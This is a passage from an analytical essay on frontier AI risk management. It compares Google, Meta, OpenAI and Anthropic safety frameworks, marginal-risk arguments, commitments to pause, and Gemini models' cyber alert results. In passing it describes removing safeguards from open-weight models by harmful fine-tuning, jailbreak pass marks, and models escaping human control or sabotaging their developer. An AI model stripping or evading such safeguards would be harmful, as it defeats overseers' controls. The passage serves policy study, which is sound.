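In the pilot, the developer expects one attempt in 50 years. It gives the vetted users looser safeguards, so an attempt by one of them would be more likely to succeed than an attempt by a member of the public. The pilot is still far safer than a public release because there would be a thousand times fewer attempts.

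Only *b* changes between the public release and the open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. Many attackers lack the expensive hardware and skill needed to run and retrain the largest models. But a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download. This is why the table has 100% in the last row.

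For any single release, the estimate the developer knows least about matters most. If red-teaming gives an estimate for *b* of between 2.5% and 10% for the public release, the added harm is between $25 million and $100 million. If instead the number of attempts is uncertain, ranging from 2 to 200, the added harm is between $5 million and $500 million. More red-teaming would narrow the first range but not the second. Developers estimate attempts mainly from past incidents and monitoring, which provide little information about attackers who have never used their service.

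The formula also leaves out time. Suppose the developer learns after release that *Δp* is really 10 percentage points. The public release would then cause $100 million of expected harm a year, but the developer could withdraw it after three months and limit the total to $25 million. The open-weight release would cause $2 billion of expected harm a year, and the developer could not recall it.

The added chance of success, *Δp*, depends on what the attacker could do without the model. If a rival's model already offers almost the same help, *Δp* might fall from 5 percentage points to 0.5. All three results then fall by a factor of ten, even though the developer has not improved any safeguards. Much of the disagreement about how to weigh benefits and risks concerns this comparison with the attacker's alternatives.

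### How the deployment context changes the duties

Google also uses the deployment context to decide which rules apply. The table lists the main duties in version 3.1 for a model that has reached a CCL.

| Use of the model | Misuse CCLs | ML R&D CCLs |
|---|---|---|
| Further development | Security | Security |
| Ordinary internal use | Security | Security |
| High-risk internal use | Security | Security, deployment mitigations and review |
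| Small release to trusted testers | Security and review; Google may skip the full capability assessment | Security and review; Google may skip the full capability assessment |
| Public release | Security, deployment mitigations and review | Security, deployment mitigations and review |
| Open-weight release | As for a public release, but benefits may justify an exception to the security level | As for a public release, but benefits may justify an exception to the security level |

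Google requires deployment mitigations for misuse only when it releases a model outside the company. It is worried about misuse by outsiders, who cannot access an internal model unless they steal it. Until release, it must therefore rely on security alone to prevent that misuse.

The rule for trusted testers lets Google skip measuring what the model can do only if Google would accept the risk even from a model that had reached a CCL or TCL. In terms of the formula, this amounts to assuming a high *Δp* and relying on a very small *A*. This works only if the group stays small and its members do not share their access.

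The review now covers more releases. In version 2.0, Google required it only before "general availability", meaning public releases for production use without significant restrictions on users, so a large release with restrictions could have gone ahead without it. Version 3.1 requires a review before any external deployment.

When Google assesses misuse risk, it considers what other public models offer. For ML R&D and misalignment, it omits this factor and adds the model's own tendencies, because in high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, the danger may come from the model itself. This seems right, since a rival's badly behaved model does not make it safer for Google to let its own model write security code.

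How a developer tests a model should also depend on how it will be deployed. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, distinguishes five kinds of deployment, from internal use to an open release. For a closed release, Meta tests its safeguards against attackers who can only send requests to the model. For an open release, or one that lets customers fine-tune the model, it also considers attackers who can train the model further. In those cases, Meta trains the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most that such an attacker could get out of it.

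### The open-weights exception

For a model that has reached a misuse or ML R&D CCL, Google normally requires the recommended security level or some other adequate level. It can instead proceed if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Google would need some exception like this to publish the weights of such a model, because security controls can't protect weights that anyone can download.

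The exception replaces only the security condition. An open release is still an external deployment, so Google must also find the remaining risk of harm acceptable, which is hard when attackers can remove the safeguards. Google's most plausible argument is that similar models are already public, which makes *Δp* small. An open release of a dangerous model would therefore probably depend on this marginal risk argument, even if its benefits were large.

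Outside researchers can inspect an open model and check the developer's claims about it. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere, and people can adapt such models to languages that large companies neglect. Tse and colleagues add that security teams can use open models to find and fix weaknesses without depending on a few suppliers.

A release whose benefits outweigh its risks can still be the wrong choice if there is a better way to release the model. Suppose the public release in the example brings $3 billion of benefits a year and the open-weight release brings $3.5 billion. After subtracting expected harm of $50 million and $1 billion respectively, the public release is worth $2.95 billion and the open-weight release $2.5 billion. The open-weight release passes Google's test even though the public release is better. Google does not say that it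 would compare the two.

Tse and colleagues write that the question is often which release channel to use rather than whether to release. For models of intermediate risk, they recommend staged releases, access for vetted researchers or hosting by the developer. They reserve immediate full release for models whose risk stays broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. They also want developers to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The advice carries some weight because Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models, helped write it. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners and then to a wider group through a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A hosted stage also lets a developer see how often people attempt misuse, which is the part of the risk calculation it knows least about.

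### Does it matter what other developers have released?

Marginal risk is the risk that one release adds to what people can already do. The case for using it is that withholding what others already offer protects almost nobody. If Google's model refuses a novice who can download an equally capable model with no safeguards, the refusal delays the novice by a few minutes, while biologists and security engineers have to put up with false alarms. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than total risk, because testers can compare two models directly, while catastrophes are too rare to provide much data.

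Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of thirteen developers referred to marginal risk relative to competitors in their safety frameworks, explicitly or implicitly. They agree that lowering safeguards can seem reasonable when a rival has none, but they show that the developer must first know that the rival's model is as capable as its own and that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Both are difficult to establish from the outside, since a developer may be unsure even of its own model's capabilities. In May 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

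In the case of misuse, three further conditions have to hold. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely, since one model may be good at a step where the other fails. An attacker may also use the best-known product, so safeguards on a popular model can still protect people even if a more dangerous model exists elsewhere.

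The argument barely works for other kinds of harm, where each new model adds to the risk from existing ones. If chatbots give bad medical advice, harm grows as more people use them. If two developers each run a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one will escape is almost 2%.

The most serious objection is that every developer can make the same argument. Developer A lowers its safeguards because B's are weak, C points to A and B, and the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* compares this to a laboratory with a 1% monthly chance of starting a pandemic. That laboratory's conduct would still be unacceptable if another laboratory were just as careless.

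A commenter on the post gives an example with extreme numbers. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of being misaligned badly enough to do it. The total risk is about 89%. With only two developers, it would be about 86%, so each of the three can truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points. The commenter offered the example to correct the post's suggestion that each developer's share would be a third to a tenth of the total, and the post's author accepted the correction. But the example also strengthens the objection, because the three shares add up to less than nine points, which leaves almost all of the risk attributed to no developer.

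Risk can also build up over time, because a developer can make the marginal risk of each release as small as it likes by releasing more often and in smaller steps. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic and note that the Frontier Model Forum has itself warned of "risk creep". Tse and colleagues want developers to regularly review the cumulative risk of their successive releases.

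OpenAI has tried to guard against the race to the bottom. According to Williams and colleagues, it may lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if it rigorously confirms that the rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and share information to show that it is. If every developer followed these rules, each would remain slightly more protective than the rival it was responding to, but standards could still fall. Google attaches none of these conditions to its comparisons with other models.

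Google has also changed which models it compares its own with. In version 2.0, Google could lower its recommended security for a model no more capable than widely available ones "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Since version 3.0, it has used public models with weaker security as the comparison. This is a worse test, because a rival's weak security is no evidence that the capability is tolerable, whereas a clean record is some evidence.

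These clauses rest on a broader claim by Google that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption protects society only if other relevant organisations offer similar protection. In version 2.0, Google added that its adoption "may depend" on what others did, but it dropped that line in version 3.0. The claim is true of protecting weights when several models are equally capable, because a thief can pick the least protected one. It is much less true of the first model to reach a CCL, because there is no comparable model to steal instead. It also doesn't apply to controls on a model that might sabotage its own developer. Where the claim holds, it is a good reason for common rules, but not for any one company to lower its standards.

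A fixed baseline would solve part of the problem. Google already defines its misuse CCLs by comparison with a world without generative AI, so a model does not drop below a CCL just because rivals have caught up. Google compares the model with what rivals offer only when deciding whether to accept the risk. A developer could publish the results of both comparisons. In the example, the public release adds $50 million of expected harm compared with a world without such models, and $5 million compared with what rivals offer. Readers could then see how much of the reassurance comes from the developer's safeguards and how much from other companies' lack of them.

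In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If Anthropic relies partly on a model's low marginal risk while the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish what it knows about its competitors and how the comparison affected its decision. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

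### Who counts the benefits?

Google, Meta and Anthropic each weigh the benefits, risks and deployment context of their own models, and none of them has published a method for doing so. Leaving the decision to the developer is a weakness, because the developer earns money from a release while much of the harm would fall on people who never used the model. Feakins and colleagues write that safety management requires regulators, users and developers to decide how much remaining risk to tolerate. They give nuclear power as an example of a technology whose risk nobody can reduce to zero.

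Meta discusses benefits at greater length than Google does. At the planning stage, Meta records the benefits it expects from a model, along with the model's capabilities, intended uses and planned deployment. It concedes that measuring benefits is an "imperfect science", because benefits and risks appear gradually and at different times, the value of something like faster research is hard to quantify, and even a dollar figure doesn't show how much the gain matters to society. Meta still concludes that it should consider benefits, partly so that it chooses safeguards that reduce the risk without destroying the model's usefulness.

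Under Meta's written policy, if a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, Meta may deploy it only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", however useful the model is. Benefits can influence which safeguards Meta chooses and who gets access. The policy's new edition is more permissive about the highest risk level, where the prescribed measure changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". It is stricter about marginal risk. Meta used to ask mainly whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and the answer could be no if a rival had a similar model. It now asks mainly whether the model would be a material factor.

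Anthropic has to explain in its published risk reports whether the benefits justify the risks, and why. There is no formula for deciding this, but outsiders can at least read the reasoning and dispute it.

Even without a full method, a developer can avoid two errors. One is to count the model's entire value when the decision affects only part of it. If a model is worth $3 billion a year, three more months of work on safeguards cost at most $750 million in delayed benefits, and a filter that wrongly blocks 2% of useful requests costs perhaps $60 million a year. The other error is to measure risks against rival models but benefits as if those models didn't exist. If similar models are already available, a release adds little risk but also little benefit, so a developer that invokes marginal risk should count marginal benefits too.

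### Weighing or a fixed limit?

The best argument for weighing benefits against risks is that a limit on harm alone ignores what people lose when a developer withholds a model. A model that finds software weaknesses helps criminals break into hospitals' systems, but it also helps hospitals fix those weaknesses first. When a model reaches Meta's cyber threshold, the company plans to study the effect on both attackers and defenders, and to consider giving defenders access that others do not get. A limit based only on attacks could keep the model from defenders while attackers use other tools. Anthropic makes a related argument that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the world may end up less safe.

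The best argument for a fixed limit is that a developer's preferences can too easily change the result of weighing benefits against harms. Suppose the developer in the example is enthusiastic about openness and so estimates the benefits of open weights at $5 billion instead of $3.5 billion. The open-weight release is now worth $4 billion after subtracting the expected harm, more than the public release, even though the danger hasn't changed. A limit of $100 million of added harm a year would rule out the open-weight release under either estimate. It would also protect people who bear the risk without sharing in the benefits.

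A published limit would also give outsiders something to compare. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) asks how developers could more consistently apply their criteria for accepting risk, so that outsiders can interpret them. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, MIRI, a research institute that expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster, challenges developers who consider the chance of catastrophe acceptably low to put numbers on that belief. Google has published no number for "acceptable" risk.

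But a numerical threshold is not necessarily strict. Meta illustrates its criteria for biological risk with a refusal test in which the model must respond safely to at least 80% of requests, and to at least 40% when testers use typical jailbreaks. A model could pass while responding unsafely to up to 60% of the jailbreak requests. Meta says it may require more where the model or its deployment is riskier, and other safeguards may catch some of the unsafe answers. Still, a developer can easily pass a test like this without knowing how much harm the release would add.

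The two approaches work better together. The developer can first use a limit to rule out releases that are too dangerous, and then weigh benefits and risks to choose among the rest. With a limit of $100 million, the pilot and the public release remain, and the public release is the better choice because it helps far more people. This result depends on the estimates, though. If there are 200 attempts a year instead of 20, the public release adds $500 million of expected harm and exceeds the limit too. A developer that sets a limit must therefore say beforehand whether it applies to the best guess or to a pessimistic one.

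## How firmly can a developer commit in advance, and when must it stop?

A limit on harm protects people only if the developer stops when it cannot meet the limit. Stopping is expensive, and a developer often learns that it should stop when the model is almost ready and customers are waiting. Since 2023, governments and companies have tried to settle the question earlier, by having developers promise, before they have built a dangerous model, what they will do.

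### What governments and companies agreed in 2023 and 2024

The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) describes a procedure in which a developer sets risk thresholds in advance and commits to specific safeguards for each one. The developer also prepares to pause development or deployment if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are in place. Preparation includes warning customers that they might lose access and planning how to limit the disruption. The thresholds should be based on observations specific enough that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model has reached one.

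The UK government offered this as a summary of promising practices and did not require any of them. It also expected advance promises to be imperfect, because tests would not reliably detect every risk and safeguards chosen beforehand might prove too weak. The developer should therefore reassess the remaining risk after putting the safeguards in place.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how they would choose safeguards that keep risks below them. This is looser than the British procedure, in which developers commit to the safeguards themselves. The Seoul text is firmer about stopping, because the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below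 the thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

### Google's promise to pause

Google published version 1.0 of its framework a few days before the summit. Under it, if a model passed the early warning evaluations before the right safeguards were ready, Google "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add other protocols, such as more precise early warning evaluations. Google could therefore keep training while it tested more closely. The firm part of the promise was that, whichever option Google chose, no model would reach a CCL without appropriate security, and no model with a CCL would be deployed without appropriate deployment mitigations.

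| Version | If safeguards are not ready | Condition for release once a model has reached a CCL |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Google "would" hold deployment or development, or add protocols | Appropriate deployment mitigations |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | The response plan "may involve" a hold until Google can apply adequate safeguards | A corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate (only for unrestricted public releases) |
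| 3.0 (September 2025) | No mention of a hold | The "appropriate governance function" finds the safety case adequate (all external releases) |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | No mention of a hold | The same function finds the residual risk acceptable, with a safety case (all external releases) |

Version 3.1 no longer contains an explicit duty to pause. Its approval rule still implies a duty to hold back a release, because Google allows external deployment only after the internal body has accepted the risk. If the safeguards are not ready and the body does its job, Google delays the release.

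The position on training is weaker. Google deems further development acceptable if security reaches the recommended level, or if it judges the existing level adequate for some other reason. It does not say what happens if neither is true. A reader can infer that training should stop, but Google has not explicitly promised to stop it. In version 2.0, Google had already dropped its 2024 promise that no model would reach a CCL without appropriate security.

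Version 3.1 also lets Google wait until a model reaches a CCL or TCL to choose specific safeguards, based on the threats at that time. Google explains that it cannot always anticipate what will suit models beyond the current frontier. The recommended security levels are still fixed in advance, subject to the exceptions for open releases and rivals' models.

Some revisions made the framework firmer. In version 3.0, Google introduced its conditions for accepting risk with "for example", which left room for other grounds. Google removed those words in version 3.1. But it has become harder to tell who could enforce a stop. In version 2.0, Google named three internal councils that might review and approve a response plan, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council. Later versions do not name them. The GovAI review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, points out that readers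 cannot tell who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

The UK government included reducing access to a deployed model among the steps a developer should prepare to take. Google says it may update its safeguards and safety case after an incident, but it does not explicitly promise to withdraw a model while it does so.

### Aims and commitments

Within days of version 1.0's release, one critic objected that it contained aims but no commitments. Google repeatedly used the word "aim" but never "commit", and it was only "aiming" to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute. More importantly, the critic pointed out that Google had not said which safeguards it would apply after which test results, so nobody could accuse it of breaking a promise to apply the right ones.

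The criticism was mostly fair, though it passed over the sentence about putting work on hold, which was stronger than an aim. Later versions answered several parts of it:

- **Safeguards for each threshold.** Since version 2.0, Google has recommended a security level for each misuse and ML R&D CCL. It has not done the same for deployment mitigations, where it follows a process.
- **Internal use.** The critic could not tell whether "deployment" included use inside the company. Google extended the review to large-scale internal deployments in version 3.0, for ML R&D only, and version 3.1 covers high-risk ones.
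- **Changes after release.** Versions 3.0 and 3.1 provide for monitoring after release and for reassessing models that have gained important capabilities.
- **Revision of the framework.** In version 3.0, Google promised to update the framework at least once a year. In version 3.1, it promises to review it that often.

The complaint about outside accountability still stands, since Google involves external experts only "as needed". Google's language has become firmer, with "will" appearing much more often, but mainly about steps such as assessing a model, writing a safety case and submitting it for review. A promise to hold a review is easier to keep than a promise to reach a certain level of protection, because reviewers can approve whatever protection is available.

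### OpenAI's halt at the Critical threshold

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, if a model reaches the Critical threshold for biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

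OpenAI wrote this rule without knowing what a Critical standard would contain. A developer that cannot yet name the right safeguards can still decide what to do in the meantime, and halting by default gives it a strong reason to identify them early. Google's version 3.1 has no default halt for training.

OpenAI still has some discretion over the halt. It writes the standard for ending the halt, although the safeguards must also reduce the risk sufficiently while development continues. OpenAI also expected to revise the framework before any model became Critical, so the rule might have changed before it applied. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, makes recommendations, but senior management can reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group tries to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours narrow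 restrictions over long stops. Even so, OpenAI is willing to stop in some circumstances, since it put a major training run on hold in 2026.

OpenAI can lower its safeguards, under certain conditions, in response to a less careful rival. The clause that allows this covers both High and Critical capabilities, so it could also make the standard that ends a halt easier to meet. But the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from rivals' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so a rival's carelessness could influence a release even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. OpenAI attaches none of the clause's conditions to this judgement, though it promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

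### Anthropic's early promises

Anthropic began with the firmest promise of the three companies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched capability levels with required safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

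Anthropic had already loosened some of the details by then. In October 2024, it extended the required interval between tests from three months of fine-tuning progress to six, because the old schedule made teams test frequently when they should have been improving the tests. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer because the science of evaluation could not support such a precise number. It changed a threshold for models that can copy themselves and acquire resources into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that the capabilities it first had in mind did not need those safeguards.

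Another change in October 2024 made Anthropic's policy stricter by requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold, instead of relying on a fixed set of tests. A model without a convincing case would need the stronger safeguards even if nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections. It had not confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. The protections included classifiers, bug bounties and tighter security for the model's weights.

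The episode is good evidence that a developer can keep a promise to add safeguards under uncertainty. It is weaker evidence that the developer would keep a promise to stop, because Anthropic had the safeguards ready and could release the model on time. Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard earlier that month, so that its defenses no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that, for the weapons threat, a universal jailbreak was a more likely route to mass misuse than theft, and that the few employees who could steal the model hardly affected the risk. The argument is plausible, but when a company changes a requirement just before it applies, it is hard for outsiders to know whether the company did so for its stated reason or to meet the deadline.

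An example shows why stopping is much harder. Suppose a developer sees a 20% chance that its new model has crossed a threshold, and that a model past the threshold would add $1 billion of expected harm a year without safeguards. The expected harm is then $200 million a year, so a filter that prevents most of it and costs $60 million a year is clearly worth having. Now suppose the filter needs another three months of work and the model brings $3 billion of benefits a year. Waiting for the filter would avoid $50 million of expected harm but forgo $750 million of benefits.

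A developer that weighs each case this way will often add safeguards and rarely pause. In the example, waiting would be worthwhile only if a dangerous model added more than $15 billion of expected harm a year, equivalent to a 5% yearly chance of a $300 billion catastrophe. Nobody can measure such a chance well enough to settle an argument a week before launch. A promise to pause therefore changes the developer's behavior more than a promise to add safeguards, because the developer is less likely to choose a pause without a promise.

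### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace, which is also its reason for weighing its risks against those of its rivals. Anthropic withdrew the unconditional promise in anticipation of this situation, which it acknowledges "has not yet arisen".

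Separating Anthropic's recommendations for developers from its own plans shows the gap between them. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers protect against even well-resourced attackers, probably with security close to SL4. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to an attack, and share policy proposals with governments.

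The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress doubles in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend points to still faster progress. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

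| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay as needed until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs |
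| Strong evidence that a rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A rival has or will soon have such a model without a strong safety argument, or the evidence is unclear | No promised delay, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row may well be the most common case. Suppose five rivals are close to building a highly capable model, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument. The chance that all five can is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them, and companies keep much of that evidence secret. One careless or secretive rival can therefore release Anthropic from the duty to delay.

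Conditional promises are still useful. A company that would pause if others were careful has a reason to say so, because its rivals may feel the same and be waiting for someone else to say it first. If several companies made such promises and published evidence of their safeguards, each would have less reason to fear that the others would exploit a pause. These promises work much better if companies can check each other's claims.

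The threshold has been hard to define. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July 2026. In July, it decided that if overall progress is steady or slowing, a model does not cross the threshold merely because progress would be far slower without AI. That is a reasonable way to identify runaway acceleration, but Anthropic was still adjusting the trigger for its strongest promises months after making them.

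Some promises in Anthropic's current policy do not depend on rivals. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against known chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as they are now, and to publish a risk report every three to six months. If it finds that a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It also promises to keep its practices in line with its reports or disclose the differences, and to commission a review of whether it followed its procedures about once a year. By contrast, it describes the goals in its published safety roadmap as targets. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current on 2 December.

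Most of these promises are about what Anthropic publishes and how it makes decisions. An outsider can check whether Anthropic published a report on time, but Anthropic can meet that deadline and still use the report to defend a bad decision.

Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes the steps it has taken as voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company can evidently pause without a binding promise, and Anthropic's policy allows for that. But rivals and customers could not have relied on the pause beforehand, and a pause in general release is narrower than the halt in training that the original policy envisaged.

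### The case for fixing promises early

Suppose a plan requires that no red-team member find a universal jailbreak within 100 hours, and a tester finds one after 95 hours, six days before the launch. Someone will argue that 95 is almost 100, that real attackers are less skilled, or that a rival will launch next week. Each argument may be sincere, and some may be right. But because the developer fixed the figure in advance, it has to change the rule openly or delay the launch, whereas without a fixed figure it could call the result acceptable.

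Advance promises also affect how staff spend their time in the months before a test. Anthropic counts this "forcing function" among the successes of its earlier policy. It explains that safety work needs cooperation and sometimes sacrifices from several parts of the company, and can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. A team is more likely to get that cooperation when missing its deadline would block a release.

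The best evidence against fixed promises also comes from Anthropic. It found that some of its detailed rules had become outdated, that one threshold covered capabilities less dangerous than it had feared, and that lists of required controls were too rigid for future models. A developer that follows an outdated rule wastes effort it could have put into a better safeguard, and it may miss a danger that nobody foresaw when the rule was written.

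But these are mostly reasons to leave the choice of measures open. They do not justify leaving open whether the developer will stop when it has no adequate measures. If a better filter appears, the developer can use it and still hold the release until the filter passes the test.

The argument about rivals applies to stopping, but it is weaker when the company is ahead, as Anthropic recognises in the first row of the table. It is also weak when a few weeks' delay would be enough to finish a safeguard.

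### Which parts can a developer fix early?

Timing gives a useful guide. If a safeguard takes *L* months to build, the warning comes *B* months before the model reaches the dangerous level, and the developer started work *h* months before the warning, then it has to pause for about

*L* − *B* − *h* months

or not at all if the result is zero or less. Suppose better security takes nine months and the buffer lasts three. A developer that waits for the warning must pause for six months. One that started six months before the warning does not have to pause. Developers should therefore commit earliest to the safeguards that take longest to build, which usually means security.

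Before training, a developer can also set the tests and thresholds, who decides, and what happens if the safeguards are not ready. By default, a release should wait, and training that would raise the dangerous capability should stop until the weights are secure. The developer should say what would end the stop, since otherwise management can end it whenever waiting becomes inconvenient. To handle uncertainty, the developer can also require the stronger safeguards unless it can show that the model is far enough from the threshold.

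Other parts need to wait for the warning because they depend on what the model can do and who might misuse it, such as the threat model, the number of red-team hours, the pass mark and the limit on added harm. The developer should still set these before it sees how the safeguards perform. It can change how it designs classifiers, monitors use and fixes particular jailbreaks at any time, as long as the result has to meet the same pass mark. In the Heron 2 plan, for example, the developer promises to block 99% of known attack prompts but can change how it does so.

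Even good rules will need changing. A developer can limit the temptation to weaken them by publishing each change with its reasons and by applying a weaker rule only to later models, never to one that has already triggered a warning. Stricter rules can apply immediately. This approach would have made Anthropic's May 2025 change easier to trust, because the narrower security standard would not have applied to Claude Opus 4.

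Any exception that lets the developer relax safeguards in response to a rival's recklessness also belongs in the early part of the plan. The developer should state what evidence about a rival would count, which safeguards it might relax and how far, and who must approve and announce the change. Security against theft and controls on the model's own behaviour could stay outside the exception. If the developer waits until a rival has launched, it will be deciding how far to relax its safeguards while losing customers to that rival.

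## What did Google do when Gemini models reached their alert thresholds?

Four Gemini models, from Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 to Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026, reached an alert threshold, and Google released all four. All of them reached the threshold for cyberattacks, and one also reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google did not declare that any of them had reached a critical capability level (CCL), but it could not tell at the time of release whether the one that reached the CBRN alert threshold had also reached the CBRN CCL.

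| Model | Domain | Main result | Google's verdict | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025 report) | Cyber | Solved 6 of 12 hard challenges | Alert reached, CCL not reached | Test more often and speed up mitigations |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | CBRN | Experts found substantial help with parts of an attack | Alert reached, CCL undecided | Release with extra safeguards and study further |
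| | Cyber | Solved 4 of 12 hard challenges, some of them made harder | Alert still reached, CCL not reached | Keep testing more often |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Cyber | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, but 0 of 13 full attacks | Alert reached, CCL not reached | Keep deploying mitigations |
| | CBRN | Little help beyond what the web offers | Alert not reached | Keep the safeguards as a precaution |
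| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Cyber | Stronger than its predecessor | Alert reached, CCL not reached | Keep mitigations active |

### How a cyber score became an alert

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to set off the cyber alert. The relevant CCL, "Cyber Uplift Level 1", then covered a model that could help attackers cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack by at least 90%. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google used real attacks and expert advice to identify four skills an attacker needs: researching the target, building tools, using tools, and staying hidden. It then matched 48 challenges from an outside vendor to those skills. Eight were easy (the level of a college student), 28 medium (a graduate student) and 12 hard (an experienced security professional).

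In each challenge the model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It can run commands and write scripts, and it gets many attempts. Google counts the challenge as solved if one attempt succeeds, so the score depends on how many attempts the model gets. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of attempts, its chance of solving the challenge in *N* attempts is

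1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 64% chance in 50. Counting any success in repeated attempts makes sense for an early warning, since many attackers can easily try again, but it overstates the danger where a failed attempt would alert the target.

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 7 of the 8 easy challenges, 14 of the 28 medium ones and 6 of the 12 hard ones. Google called the last result surprisingly high and judged that the model had passed the alert threshold. Google still concluded that the model had not reached the CCL, because it struggled with many of the hard challenges, which most closely resemble real attacks.

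Simple arithmetic shows how a model can reach the alert threshold without reaching the CCL. If a model takes over a share *f* of the work in an attack, at negligible cost, the attacker's costs fall by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Taking over half the work therefore only halves the cost, and a tenfold reduction requires the model to take over 90%. Solving half of the hard challenges does not necessarily mean a model can do half of the work, so Google's experts have to judge how the two relate. Google published neither the score that triggers the cyber alert nor the score that would correspond to the CCL.

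Google thought a revised model might reach the CCL within the next few months. Its response plan included "testing models' cyber capabilities more frequently and accelerating mitigations for them". On 1 August 2025, Google reported that it had deployed mitigations and was testing more often. This is some evidence that it carried out the plan, though it didn't say then which cyber mitigations it meant or how often it was testing.

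Users had access to the model before Google disclosed the alert. In April, Fortune (2025) reported criticism that Google had released the model without a model card, a public summary of how a developer built and tested a model. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". In its technical report of 17 June, which covers versions up to that month, Google did not say which version first crossed the threshold.

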